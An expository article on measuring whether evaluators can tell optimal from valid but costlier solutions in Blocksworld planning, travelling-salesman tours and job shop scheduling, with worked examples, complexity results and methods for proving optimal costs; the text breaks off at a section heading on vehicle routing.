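# Judging the quality of plans and tours when the optimal cost is known

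## Valid solutions, optimal solutions and what the evaluator must tell apart

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, routing means finding a way through a set of places, and scheduling means finding a timetable that gets a set of jobs done. Most of these problems have many solutions that work, and those solutions differ in cost. For some problems, a computer can find the lowest possible cost and prove that it is the lowest. A researcher can then show an evaluator, who may be a person or an AI model, two solutions that both work, one at the lowest cost and one above it, and record which the evaluator prefers. The evaluator doesn't have to produce either solution.

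### Plans, tours and schedules

The classical planning problem is the most basic formal version of planning. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, describe it as a domain, an initial state and a goal. The domain lists the facts that can be true or false, such as "block C is on block A", and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can be taken, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. Nothing in the problem is random. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it solves the problem if it leads from the initial state to one where the goal holds.

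A tour is a route that visits every city on a list once and returns to its start. The traveling salesman problem (TSP) is to find the shortest one. Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson (1954), in *Solution of a Large-Scale Traveling-Salesman Problem*, stated the problem in roughly these words and showed that a particular tour of 49 American cities is the shortest by road.

Google's *The Job Shop Problem*, a guide for users of the company's optimisation software, describes a scheduling problem in which each job is a fixed sequence of tasks and each task needs a particular machine for a set time. A machine can work on only one task at a time, and a task must run to completion once it starts. A schedule assigns a start time to every task.

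A solution to any of these problems is valid if it obeys every rule and reaches its goal, whatever it costs. Its cost, C, is the number to minimise: the actions in a plan (or their summed costs, if some actions are dearer than others), the length of a tour, the time at which the last job in a schedule finishes. The optimal cost, C*, is the lowest cost that any valid solution of the same instance can have, an instance being one particular set of blocks, cities or jobs. The optimality gap is the excess as a share of the optimum:

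gap = (C − C*) / C*

A solution with a gap of zero is optimal, and one with a gap of 100% costs twice the optimum. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to plans. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) applies it to ten kinds of business problem, including vehicle routing and job shop scheduling.

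Google's example has three jobs, eight tasks and three machines. The tutorial first presents a valid schedule that finishes at time 12, then an optimal one that finishes at 11, so the first has a gap of 1/11, or about 9%. In the optimal schedule, one machine is idle from time 6 to time 7, although its last task could have started at 6. Starting it then would not shorten the schedule, because another machine is busy until 11. An instance can therefore have several optimal solutions, and an evaluator would be wrong to mark this schedule down for its idle time.

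### Three blocks

Blocksworld is a planning domain in which a single hand rearranges towers of blocks, moving one block at a time. Slaney and Thiébaux concede in *Blocks World* that the domain has little direct practical significance, but it is clear and simple, and they call it by far the most frequent example in the planning literature since the 1960s. In the usual version, the hand has four actions, which are to pick up a block from the table, put a block down on the table, unstack a block from another block, and stack a block on another block. It can lift only a block with nothing on top, and can stack only onto such a block. Moving one block thus takes two actions, one to lift it and one to set it down.

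Suppose that C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. This small problem is known as Sussman's anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who popularised it in the 1970s. Two valid plans for it are:

| Step | Six-action plan | Eight-action plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Unstack C from A |
| 2 | Put C down on the table | Stack C on B |
| 3 | Pick up B | Unstack C from B |
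| 4 | Stack B on C | Put C down on the table |
| 5 | Pick up A | Pick up B |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Stack B on C |
| 7 | | Pick up A |
| 8 | | Stack A on B |

No plan can take fewer than six actions. A must move from the table onto B, B must move from the table onto C, and C must move because the hand cannot lift A while C is on it. Each of the three blocks must therefore move at least once, and each move takes two actions. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) gives the general argument that every block whose position conflicts with the goal must move at least once, so the number of such blocks is a lower bound on the number of moves.

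The eight-action plan puts C on B first and then has to take it off again. Its gap is (8 − 6) / 6, or 33%. Eight is the next possible cost after six because the hand starts and finishes empty, so every lift has a matching set-down and the total is always even. Someone who worked on the two halves of the goal one at a time might clear C away and put A on B first, which would stop B from moving. Taking A off again and then completing the goal brings the total to ten actions, a gap of 67%, and that plan is also valid.

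### Four cities

Four cities, W, X, Y and Z, lie at the corners of a rectangle, in that order around the edge. W and X are 4 apart and X and Y are 3 apart, so each diagonal is 5 by Pythagoras. If a tour starts at W, the other three cities can follow in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. This counts each tour twice, once in each direction, so there are three distinct tours.

| Tour | Legs | Length | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
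| W–X–Y–Z–W | 4 + 3 + 4 + 3 | 14 | 0 |
| W–Y–X–Z–W | 5 + 3 + 5 + 3 | 16 | 2/14 = 14.3% |
| W–X–Z–Y–W | 4 + 5 + 4 + 5 | 18 | 4/14 = 28.6% |

The list is complete, which proves that 14 is the optimal cost. Listing every tour soon becomes impractical as the number of cities grows. There are (n − 1)!/2 tours of n cities, which is 181,440 for ten cities and about 1.3 × 10³⁵ for 33. Cook (2012) estimates in *In Pursuit of the Traveling Salesman* that the fastest supercomputer of 2009 would have needed about 28 trillion years to check every 33-city tour. For larger instances, solvers usually prove optimality by showing that no valid solution can cost less than some bound and then finding one that costs exactly that much.

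### Why a check for errors passes the costlier solutions

A plan checker simulates the plan's execution. VAL, the standard checker, starts from the initial state, tests whether each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes, and tests whether the goal holds at the end. It returns yes or no, and if an action's preconditions fail, it also reports the first such action, as *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) describes.

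If the six-action plan instead began by picking up A, VAL would reject it at the first step, since C is on top of A. If the plan stopped after the fourth action, all four actions would still be executable, but the goal would not hold because A would still be on the table. *Scaling LLM Planning* (2025) calls a plan sound if it is executable, valid if it also reaches the goal, and optimal if it does so at minimal cost.

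The eight-action plan passes both of VAL's tests. At step 2 the hand holds C and B is clear, so stacking C on B is allowed. The later steps are also legal, and the plan ends with A on B and B on C. The tour of length 18 is valid too, since it visits every city once and returns home. The only fault in either solution is that a shorter one exists, and the evidence for this is the shorter solution itself, which doesn't appear in the one being inspected. An evaluator who sees the eight-action plan alongside a shorter one can count the actions in each, but an evaluator who sees only the eight-action plan has to work out that a shorter one exists.

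Step 2 of the eight-action plan, stacking C on B, is a mistake only by comparison with putting C on the table and what follows from that. The rules of Blocksworld permit both actions. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* lists "an applicable but suboptimal action" as a type of error. But judging whether whole plans were optimal in that study required a second program, the planner Fast Downward, and a comparison of each plan's length with the optimum it returned.

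This sets the task apart from tests in which the worse option contains a flaw. In *Tampered ML* (2026), AI models compare two proposals for machine-learning experiments that differ by a single targeted flaw. Frontier models miss many of these flaws, but a reader who knew the subject well could in principle find the flaw by reading the worse proposal alone.

Valid but suboptimal solutions are common, largely because they are much easier to find than optimal ones. Gupta and Nau give a fast method that solves any solvable Blocksworld problem in at most twice the optimal number of moves. They also prove that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the number of blocks grows. Some people produce suboptimal plans even on small problems. Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 participants one Blocksworld problem each, with three to five blocks. Participants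 were not asked for an optimal plan, but 35 of the 39 who found a valid plan found an optimal one. The other four found suboptimal plans.

Language models often give valid solutions that are not optimal. *GraphArena* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on a range of graph problems, including the TSP, and sorted their answers into correct, suboptimal, infeasible and missing. On the six hardest kinds of problem, GPT-4o gave valid answers to 77% of the small instances and optimal answers to 47%. On the large instances, 53% of its answers were valid and 6% were optimal, so the great majority of its valid answers were suboptimal. Tso and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, which met every constraint in 80% of its vehicle-routing tasks but never came within 0.1% of the optimum.

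Systems built for routing can behave the same way. *CRAFT* (2026) compares a new route planner with an older one, LLMAP, on 1,000 of LLMAP's own queries. LLMAP returns the first workable itinerary it finds. It answered about three quarters of the queries correctly but ranked first for quality on at most 279. All of these studies measured the ability to find solutions, so they show what kinds of solutions an evaluator is likely to see, but not how well it would judge them.

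The gap between valid and optimal solutions is often modest. Across the six models in Tso and colleagues' study, valid solutions came on average within 4% to 11% of the optimum. An evaluator able to detect only large inefficiencies would miss most of these gaps.

### What a known optimum adds

When the optimal cost is unknown, it is hard even to establish that a better option existed. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, argues that most goods in an ordinary house, from the keyboard to the refrigerator, are worse than they could be in ways that the buyer never noticed and would have paid to avoid. Wentworth attributes the opposing view, that checking a solution is generally easy, to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and thinks the disagreement affects a lot, including whether people can safely hand AI safety research over to AI systems. One commenter reported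 the opposite of Wentworth's experience, that studying popular products more closely mostly turned up good ideas the commenter had not been aware of.

According to the discussion under the essay, the question is testable, but testing it would take a great deal of work, since somebody would have to research many products in depth and settle what "better" means. Wentworth admits having no idea how to write down a formal test of which refrigerator is best by one's own long-term values.

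When the optimal cost is known, the label on each solution does not depend on anyone's opinion. The eight-action plan has a higher cost than the six-action plan, and an evaluator who prefers it is mistaken. This holds only relative to the stated cost. A driver might have good reasons to take the tour of length 16, so the evaluator has to know that only length counts. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei lists agreement on what a good solution is, and ease of ranking many solutions to one problem, among the properties that make a task easy to check. Wei also notes that checking a proposed answer to a competition problem is trivial for anyone who has the answer key. In a test of evaluators, the optimal cost serves as the answer key, and the experimenter withholds it from the evaluator.

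In 1962, Procter & Gamble ran a contest offering $10,000 for the shortest round trip through 33 places in the United States. Several contestants submitted the route that mathematicians now know to be optimal, but as Cook recounts, apparently nobody in the country could guarantee that at the time. Without knowing the optimal length, the judges could rank the entries by mileage but could not confirm that the shortest one was the best possible.

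The other advantage is that an experimenter can raise the difficulty at will. Slaney and Thiébaux distribute one program that generates random Blocksworld states and another that finds optimal plans for up to about 150 blocks. Tang and colleagues used TSP instances of 4 to 9 cities in their small set and 10 to 20 in their large one. As the instances grow, the rules stay the same and the only fault is still excess cost. Few other tests of judgement allow this. Harder essays or research proposals tend to differ from easy ones in many ways at once, and the people who write the answer key may find them harder too.

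Researchers can then measure whether evaluators choose the lower-cost of two valid solutions more often than the 50% that guessing would give, and whether their accuracy falls as the number of blocks, cities or jobs increases.

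## Choosing what to ask: compare two solutions, score one, or say whether it is optimal

An experimenter who has valid solutions and a proven optimal cost can show an evaluator two solutions to the same instance and ask which has the lower cost. The evaluator can also see a single solution and either score it, for example by estimating its optimality gap, or say whether it is optimal. An evaluator could get every comparison right without knowing whether the lower-cost solution in each pair was any good.

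### Two solutions side by side

To compare two tours, an evaluator adds up the legs of each and picks the smaller total, but often doesn't need to add every leg. In the four-city example, the tours W–X–Y–Z–W and W–Y–X–Z–W share the legs X–Y and Z–W, so only the remaining legs matter, and 4 + 4 is less than 5 + 5. Plans are even easier to compare when every action costs the same, because the evaluator only has to count lines. If the steps are numbered, the last number is the plan's length. The cost of a schedule is its latest finishing time.

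None of this requires knowing what a good tour or plan looks like. Someone who had never heard of the TSP could score 100% with a calculator. The work also grows slowly, since two 20-city tours have only 40 legs in total. If an evaluator's accuracy fell on larger instances, the most likely explanation would be errors in reading or adding.

The comparison is still worth including. An evaluator who fails it probably hasn't understood what the cost is or can't follow the solutions, so there is little point in asking them anything harder. The comparison also tests judgement when the evaluator can't calculate the costs, for instance when people have a few seconds to choose between two tours drawn without distances. An AI model that receives the coordinates as text can usually calculate them.

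### One solution on its own

An evaluator can compute the cost C of a single solution from the solution itself, but not the optimal cost C*. For example, knowing that the tour W–Y–X–Z–W has length 16 isn't enough to judge it without also knowing that 14 is possible. An estimate of C* is enough for a rough score, but exact scoring requires its exact value. Exact scoring is at least as hard as deciding whether the solution is optimal, because an evaluator who knows the gap between C and C* also knows whether it is zero.

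When scores are used to measure pairwise accuracy, the tours compared should come from different instances. Suppose an evaluator scores two tours of the same cities on separate occasions, and the experimenter checks whether the shorter tour got the better score. Both tours have the same optimal cost, so ranking them by gap is the same as ranking them by length, and the evaluator could succeed by adding up each tour's length and giving longer tours worse scores. This method can fail when the tours visit different sets of cities. A tour of length 30 may be optimal for its cities and deserve a better score than a suboptimal tour of length 16 through other cities, but an evaluator who goes by length alone will rank the shorter tour higher.

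### How hard it is to judge optimality

Computer scientists classify yes/no questions by how fast the time needed to answer them grows with the size of the input. A question is in the class P if some method always answers it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. It is in NP if every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" has one. NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for every question in NP. coNP-complete questions are the hardest in coNP in the same sense.

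Papadimitriou and Steiglitz (1977) proved in *On the Complexity of Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem* that deciding whether a given tour is suboptimal is NP-complete. Deciding whether it is optimal is the same question with "yes" and "no" exchanged, so it is coNP-complete.

The proof starts with n towns, direct roads between some pairs, and a known one-way route that visits every town once by road. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz first show that, even with this route given, deciding whether there is also a round trip by road that visits every town once is NP-complete. Now let the distance between two towns be 1 if a road joins them and 2 if none does. If no road joins the ends of the one-way route, closing it gives a tour with n − 1 legs of length 1 and one leg of length 2, for a total of n + 1. Any shorter tour must have length n and use only roads. The tour is therefore suboptimal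 exactly when a round trip by road exists, so a method for deciding whether the tour is optimal would also decide whether that round trip exists.

In this construction the gap is only 1/n, or 2% for 50 towns. With arbitrary distances, larger gaps are not necessarily easier to detect. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz get the same result for any fixed gap by making the missing roads longer. With 50 towns and a distance of 52 wherever there is no road, the tour in hand has length 49 + 52 = 101, while the optimal cost is either 50 or 101. Nobody knows a fast general method for telling whether the tour is optimal or more than twice as long as the optimal one.

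The problem is easier on real maps, where going from one town to another through a third is never shorter than going direct. This condition is called the triangle inequality. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz note that when it holds, fast methods exist that always come within 50% of the optimum. Such a method will find a shorter tour whenever the tour being judged is more than 50% longer than the optimum. The distances 1 and 2 also obey the triangle inequality, though, so the difficulty with small gaps remains.

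For planning, the usual yes/no question is whether a plan exists with at most a given length. Gupta and Nau showed that this question is NP-complete for Blocksworld. They trace the difficulty to what they call deadlocks. Suppose A sits on B and B on C, while D stands alone, and the goal is to have A on B and B on D. Only A and B are out of place, which suggests two moves, but A must first come off B and later go back on, so the optimum is three moves, or six actions. A deadlock can involve one block that is in its own way, as A is here, or two blocks that are in each other's way. When many deadlocks overlap, it is hard to choose which blocks to set aside to break them all in the fewest moves.

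Gupta and Nau also show that without deadlocks a simple method finds an optimal plan quickly, and that this plan takes exactly one move for each block out of place. Sussman's anomaly, the three-block problem above, has no deadlocks. For such problems, an evaluator could double the number of misplaced blocks to get the optimal number of actions, and judge any plan against that. An experimenter who wants to test more than this shortcut has to include problems with deadlocks.

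Planning in general is harder. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that the bounded-length question is PSPACE-complete for STRIPS, the standard formal language for classical planning. PSPACE is the class of questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One reason for the extra difficulty is that even the shortest plan can be very long, so a "yes" answer may have no short plan to confirm it. Twenty facts that can each be true or false allow more than a million states, and a plan may have to pass through a large share of them.

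Judging optimality is somewhat easier for an evaluator than Bylander's result suggests, because the evaluator has a written plan. *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification* (Lin, Olz and colleagues, 2024) shows that judging whether a plan length is optimal is PSPACE-complete if the evaluator gets only the length. If the plan is written out, the problem is coNP-complete, since any shorter plan would take less space to write than the one given. In general, deciding whether a plan is within some number of steps of the optimum is just as hard as deciding whether it is optimal. Checking whether a plan is valid, by contrast, is in P.

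All these results carry the caveat that nobody has proved that NP-complete questions lack fast methods. This is the P versus NP problem, which Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026) describes as whether a computer that can quickly check a solution can also quickly find it. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no. OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs on a related mathematical problem in November 2026, but P versus NP is still open. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he does not expect to live to see people or machines settle it.

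Fortnow also points out that P and NP could differ while practical solvers and neural networks still do well on the problems people care about. The classes describe the worst cases as instances grow, so they don't determine how hard it is to judge a particular tour of ten cities, which a laptop can do by trying every alternative. If P and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe, no evaluator can learn a quick test of optimality that works on every instance of every size.

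### Asking for the cheaper solution

Proving that a solution is optimal is generally harder than proving that it is not. One shorter tour proves that the tour of length 16 is not optimal, but proving that 14 is optimal required listing every tour, which is infeasible for large instances. Some optimal solutions do have short proofs of optimality, as the three-block plan does, but if every optimal tour had one, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

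Whenever an evaluator answers "not optimal", the experimenter can ask it for a lower-cost solution and use a program to check that the solution is valid and does cost less. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz describe the same task as a routine called IMPROVE, which takes a tour and returns either a better one or "no".

Asking an evaluator to produce a lower-cost solution when it says one exists makes lucky guesses much rarer. If half the solutions are optimal, a yes/no answer is right half the time by chance, whereas a random ordering of 20 cities will almost never beat a tour that is 5% too long. The experimenter also doesn't have to interpret the evaluator's explanation, which may be fluent and wrong. A lower-cost solution proves that the original was not optimal even if the experimenter doesn't know the optimal cost, so the same question works on instances too large to solve. The experimenter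 still needs the optimal cost to mark an answer that no lower-cost solution exists.

How much work the evaluator has to do depends on the flaw. Deleting steps 2 and 3 of the eight-action plan leaves the six-action plan, but Lin and colleagues cite earlier proofs that deciding whether a plan can be shortened just by deleting actions is NP-complete in general. An evaluator who tries a limited set of small changes to a tour and finds no improvement has shown only that the tour is a local optimum for those changes. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz prove that, unless P equals NP, no quickly searchable set of changes can guarantee that a local optimum is within any fixed gap of the true optimum. This result again applies to arbitrary distances.

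The stricter question gives no credit for justified suspicion. A dispatcher who has seen hundreds of delivery routes across the same town may be right that today's is too long without being able to say which stops to reorder, yet would score the same as someone who noticed nothing. An evaluator can also earn full marks without judging the original solution, by solving the instance from scratch and submitting the result.

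It seems best to ask first whether a solution is optimal, then for a better one, and to record both answers. The evaluator can respond to a suboptimal solution in three ways: accept it, reject it but fail to improve it, or reject it and improve it. If it rejects suboptimal solutions without improving them much more often than it rejects optimal ones, it is detecting flaws it cannot fix. If the two rates are equal, the rejections without an improvement are probably guesses.

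### Is checking easier than solving?

Many people expect evaluators to do well on such tests because they think checking a solution is easier than finding one. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes a version of this argument by treating reasoning as a path through a network of intermediate conclusions. A solver has to find a path from the starting point to the answer, while a verifier only has to check that each step of a given path is legitimate.

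Some experiments support this. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trained a small language model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips like those in Papadimitriou and Steiglitz's proof, using only the available roads. The model accurately told correct cycles from incorrect ones but could not generate a single correct one. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three frontier models check their own solutions to hard mathematics problems step by step. Measured against human annotations, each model consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right when solving the problems. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a model that approved every step would have scored the same on both measures.

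Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, reject the inference from complexity theory that language models should be better at checking solutions than at finding them. In their view, a language model does approximate retrieval, producing text that resembles its training data, and does not carry out a step-by-step procedure. It should therefore make no difference that the best procedure for checking is shorter than the best one for solving. They add that there is no reason to expect a model to criticise well unless its training included "corrections data", examples of errors being put right, as well as correct solutions. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, make the same argument and support it with tests, again of validity, in which GPT-4's criticism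 of its own answers usually made the results worse, largely because it rejected valid ones.

The reply depends on a condition that looks weaker than it did in 2024. Kambhampati and colleagues argue partly from the constant time a model takes to produce each word, and they set aside prompts that have the model reason step by step because they see these as changing the question. But current models routinely reason at length before they answer. Basu and Sabin report that an Anthropic mathematician released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with the company's model Claude, which is hard to describe as approximate retrieval. The point about training has held up better. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained only to judge their own solutions became about as good at solving problems as models trained only to solve them, and their reasoning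 was shorter. So training can teach a model to judge solutions, and how well a model judges may depend on whether it had that training.

A narrower version of the reply does not depend on one's view of retrieval. Complexity theory describes the best possible method, and an evaluator, human or AI, may not be using it. *The Future of Facts* (2026), which concerns factual questions, cites work that found no advantage for verification on one set of such questions, and other work on different tasks where models generated better than they verified. Whether generation or verification is easier seems to depend on the task and the model.

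However, the premise both sides are arguing about does not apply to optimality. The classical argument is about problems whose solutions a program can check quickly, such as whether a plan is valid. In the path picture, a verifier that checks each step of the eight-action plan will approve it, just as VAL does. But to find out whether a shorter path exists, the verifier has to search, as the solver does.

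The stricter question brings judging and solving even closer, because an evaluator who can always produce a shorter Blocksworld plan when one exists can reach an optimal plan by repeated repairs. Gupta and Nau's quick method gives a starting plan at most twice as long as the optimum. If that plan has 20 moves, the optimum has at least 10. Each repair saves at least one move, so the plan is optimal after at most ten repairs.

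Anyone who can solve an instance to optimality can judge every solution to it by comparing costs. Judging optimality should therefore be no harder than solving if the evaluator solves the instance first, but complexity theory gives no general reason to expect it to be easier. Only experiments can show whether models that find optimal solutions use that ability when judging.

The table lists what each question is good for, assuming the evaluator knows the solutions are valid and knows the cost.

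| Question | What it tests | Chance level | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these two solutions costs less? | Careful reading and arithmetic, or judgement by eye if the evaluator cannot calculate the costs | 50% | Checking that the evaluator understands the cost; tests with pictures and a time limit |
| How far above the optimum is this solution? | Estimating the optimal cost | 50% for pairs of scores from different instances; for the estimates themselves, the error from always giving the average gap | Ranking solutions to many different instances |
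| Is this solution optimal? | Knowing or sensing whether a cheaper solution exists | 50% if half the solutions are optimal | Measuring judgement, including suspicions the evaluator cannot back up |
| Can you give a cheaper solution? | Finding an improvement, which comes close to solving | 1 in 3 for the four-city tour of length 16; near zero for large instances with small gaps | Confirming that a verdict of "not optimal" is more than a guess |

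## Finding problems whose optimal cost can be proven

To check an evaluator's claim that a solution is optimal, an experimenter needs the optimal cost C* and a proof that it is correct. This proof, called a certificate of optimality, is usually a lower bound equal to the cost of a known solution. Programs can produce these proofs for many planning, routing and scheduling problems, but the size of problem they can handle varies widely, and some published "optimal" values turn out to be wrong.

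### Searching for the shortest plan

A planner can find C* by searching through states. In Blocksworld, a state is one arrangement of the blocks in towers. The planner starts from the initial state, tries every action the rules allow, and does the same from each new state it reaches. The number of states grows from 13 with three blocks to almost 59 million with ten, so the planner has to avoid examining most of them.

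The search method A* can prove that a plan is optimal by using a heuristic, an estimate of the cost of reaching the goal from a given state. A heuristic is admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining cost. A* adds this estimate to the cost of the actions taken so far and always continues from the state with the lowest sum. With an admissible heuristic, the sum is a lower bound on the cost of every plan that starts with those actions. When the state with the lowest sum satisfies the goal, no other plan can be cheaper, so the plan that reached it is optimal.

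The three-block problem above shows how this works. A simple admissible heuristic counts the lifts and set-downs that misplaced blocks still need, which is six at the start. After lifting C off A, the planner can put it on the table or on B. Moving C to the table takes two actions and leaves only A and B to move, so the sum is 2 + 4 = 6. Moving C onto B also takes two actions but leaves all three blocks to move, so the sum is 2 + 6 = 8. A* therefore continues from the state with C on the table and finds the six-action plan without exploring further from the state with C on B.

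That heuristic works only for Blocksworld. Helmert and Domshlak describe a planner that combines A* with LM-Cut ("landmark cut"), an admissible heuristic for planning problems in general. It runs on Fast Downward, which Helmert built to search forward from the initial state (*The Fast Downward Planning System*, 2006).

LM-Cut works on a simplified problem in which actions never make a fact false, so a block that becomes clear stays clear. Every plan for the real problem also solves the simplified one, so the optimal cost of the simplified problem can't be higher than that of the real one. LM-Cut finds a set of actions such that every plan must include at least one of them, and adds the lowest action cost in the set to its estimate. It then subtracts that amount from the cost of every action in the set, so that no cost is counted twice, and looks for another set. Helmert and Domshlak found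 that the total is usually very close to the optimal cost of the simplified problem.

Even so, the search can run out of time on fairly small instances. Bohnet and colleagues gave A* with LM-Cut 60 seconds for each of their Blocksworld problems, and their results list only one success, on a problem with an optimal cost of five actions. It failed on a problem with two towers of five to eight blocks. Someone who needs to solve each instance only once could allow much more time, for example by leaving the planner running overnight. Programs written for a single domain can also handle much larger problems. Slaney and Thiébaux's Blocksworld solver has a limit of about 150 blocks.

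Reporting that Fast Downward was used is not enough to establish C*, because some planners built on it don't guarantee optimal plans. LAMA-2011, for example, gives up that guarantee in exchange for speed, and on one of Bohnet and colleagues' problems it returned a plan of 94 actions where 70 were enough. For this reason, *Position*, a guide by Katz, Kokel and colleagues to rigorous research on planning with language models, advises researchers to report the algorithm, heuristic and configuration.

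### Calculating the cost from a formula

Bohnet and colleagues avoid the search by building Blocksworld problems whose optimal cost follows from a formula. The goal is to stack certain blocks, the target blocks, into one tower, and all other blocks may end up anywhere. The depth of a target block b is the number of blocks on top of it at the start. Then

C* = (sum of 2 × depth(b) over all target blocks) + 2 × (number of target blocks − 1)

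Each block covering a target has to move to the table, which takes two actions. The lowest target in the goal tower stays where it is, and each of the other targets then has to move into place, which takes another two actions.

The smallest problem in one of their sets has 50 blocks in six towers, and the goal is to have block b3 on block b16. At the start, b3 has seven blocks on top of it and b16 has three. The formula gives

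C* = 2 × 7 + 2 × 3 + 2 × (2 − 1) = 22

Gupta and Nau's lower bound confirms this. The ten covering blocks and b3 all have to move, and each move takes two actions, so any plan needs at least 22 actions. A plan that makes only those eleven moves meets the bound.

The formula assumes that no two target blocks start in the same tower and that the lowest target can stay where it is. Without the first restriction, it can overestimate the cost. Suppose A sits on B and B on C, while D stands alone, and the goal is to have B on A and A on D. B is the only target with anything on top of it, so the formula gives 2 × 1 + 2 × (3 − 1) = 6 actions. But four are enough, because A can go straight from B to D, and B can then go onto A. The formula gives too many because it counts A twice, as an obstacle and as a target. Bohnet and colleagues use a different formula for problems with two targets per tower.

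They also apply the original formula to problems with a single target in a very tall tower, but the optimal costs they list, such as 5 and 21, are odd, while the formula can only give even numbers. An odd cost would make sense if the goal were to hold the target block, since the last lift would then have no matching set-down. Anyone who reuses a formula like this should first compare it with an optimal planner's answers on small instances.

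A formula has the great advantage of working for problems of any size. The largest cost Bohnet and colleagues list is 1,614 actions, for a problem with 207 towers, and they obtained it without search. The disadvantage is that the restrictions rule out deadlocks, so an evaluator can get C* just by counting the blocks that must move and doubling the count. Counting still takes some work, because the problem description lists which block is on which in a scrambled order. If an evaluator's accuracy fell on larger problems of this kind, the cause would probably be mistakes in tracing the towers, not a failure to find better plans.

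### Labelling a plan as invalid, suboptimal or optimal

*LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that covers five domains, including Blocksworld, and doesn't rely on a formula. Its program generates a problem and finds an optimal plan with SymK, a planner that guarantees optimality. It then adds constraints that this plan violates, checks that the problem is still solvable, and runs SymK again to get the new C*. In one example, an agent has to walk through several rooms to a red ball. The shortest plan takes four actions, but it takes 14 when a certain door must stay locked and the agent must deliver a box on the way. Generating a problem takes 1 to 100 seconds on an ordinary PC.

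Once C* is available, a short procedure labels any plan:

1. Match each line of the plan to an action in the domain. If a line doesn't follow the required format, use the action with the most similar spelling.
2. Simulate the actions in order. If one of them isn't allowed, or breaks a constraint, the plan is invalid.
3. If the goal doesn't hold after the last action, the plan is invalid.
4. If the plan has more than C* actions, it is suboptimal. Otherwise it is optimal.

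For the three-block problem, the procedure would label the six-action plan optimal, the eight-action plan suboptimal, and a plan that starts by picking up A invalid. It never compares a plan with a stored solution, so it treats all optimal plans alike.

Mantenoglou and colleagues wrote this procedure to grade plans that language models produce. Using it to test evaluators requires two changes. The first step must not correct misspelt actions, because the label would then apply to the corrected plan rather than the one the evaluator sees. The last step currently labels a valid plan with fewer than C* actions as optimal. It should report an error instead, because such a plan would prove that the stored C* is wrong.

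### Proving that a tour is the shortest

A laptop can list all the tours for about ten cities. Twelve cities have about 20 million tours, and 15 have about 44 billion. Listing every tour also gives their lengths and shows how many tie for the shortest.

Larger instances need branch and cut, a method that grew out of work by Dantzig and colleagues in 1954. As Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (1998) explain in *On the solution of traveling salesman problems*, a tour can be written as a list of numbers, one for each pair of cities, with 1 if the tour uses the leg between them and 0 if it doesn't. The numbers for the legs at each city add up to 2, because a tour arrives once and leaves once.

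The method starts with an easier problem, called a relaxation, which keeps the rule that the numbers at each city add up to 2 but allows fractions between 0 and 1. This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. Every real tour obeys the relaxed rules, so the lowest length under those rules is a lower bound on C*.

Suppose six towns lie on two islands, three on each. Travelling between two towns takes 1 hour on the same island and 10 hours across the water. The shortest solution under the relaxed rules is a separate loop on each island, with six 1-hour legs in total. This solution is not a valid tour because the loops are not connected, but it gives a lower bound of 6 hours.

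The next step is to add a cut, a rule that all tours obey but the current answer breaks. Here the rule is that at least two legs must cross the water, since a tour has to leave each island and come back. A tour has six legs, so the lower bound is now 2 × 10 + 4 × 1 = 24 hours. The tour that visits the three towns on one island and then the three on the other takes exactly 24 hours, so it is optimal.

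In larger problems, the answer often still contains fractions after the program has run out of useful cuts. The program then branches by picking a leg with a fractional number and solving the problem twice, once with the leg required and once with it forbidden. Every tour falls into one of these two cases. Suppose the best tour so far has length 100, all distances are whole numbers, and the lower bounds in the two cases are 99.3 and 101. A tour in the first case must have a length of at least 100, because lengths are whole numbers, and a tour in the second must have a length of at least 101, so no tour can be shorter than the best one so far. If one of the bounds were 97, the program would continue adding cuts and branching in that case.

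Concorde, a program based on this approach, has solved every instance in TSPLIB, a standard collection of TSP problems. The largest has 85,900 cities and comes from chip design at Bell Laboratories in the 1980s. According to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*, the computation ran in 2005 and 2006, and the shortest tour has a length of 142,382,641 units. Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009), in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*, published a program and data that let others check the proof of optimality without repeating the search. Tests of evaluators don't need tours this long. Concorde easily finds C* for the sizes that a person or a language model could reasonably read, up to perhaps a few hundred cities.

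### Best-known values in vehicle routing

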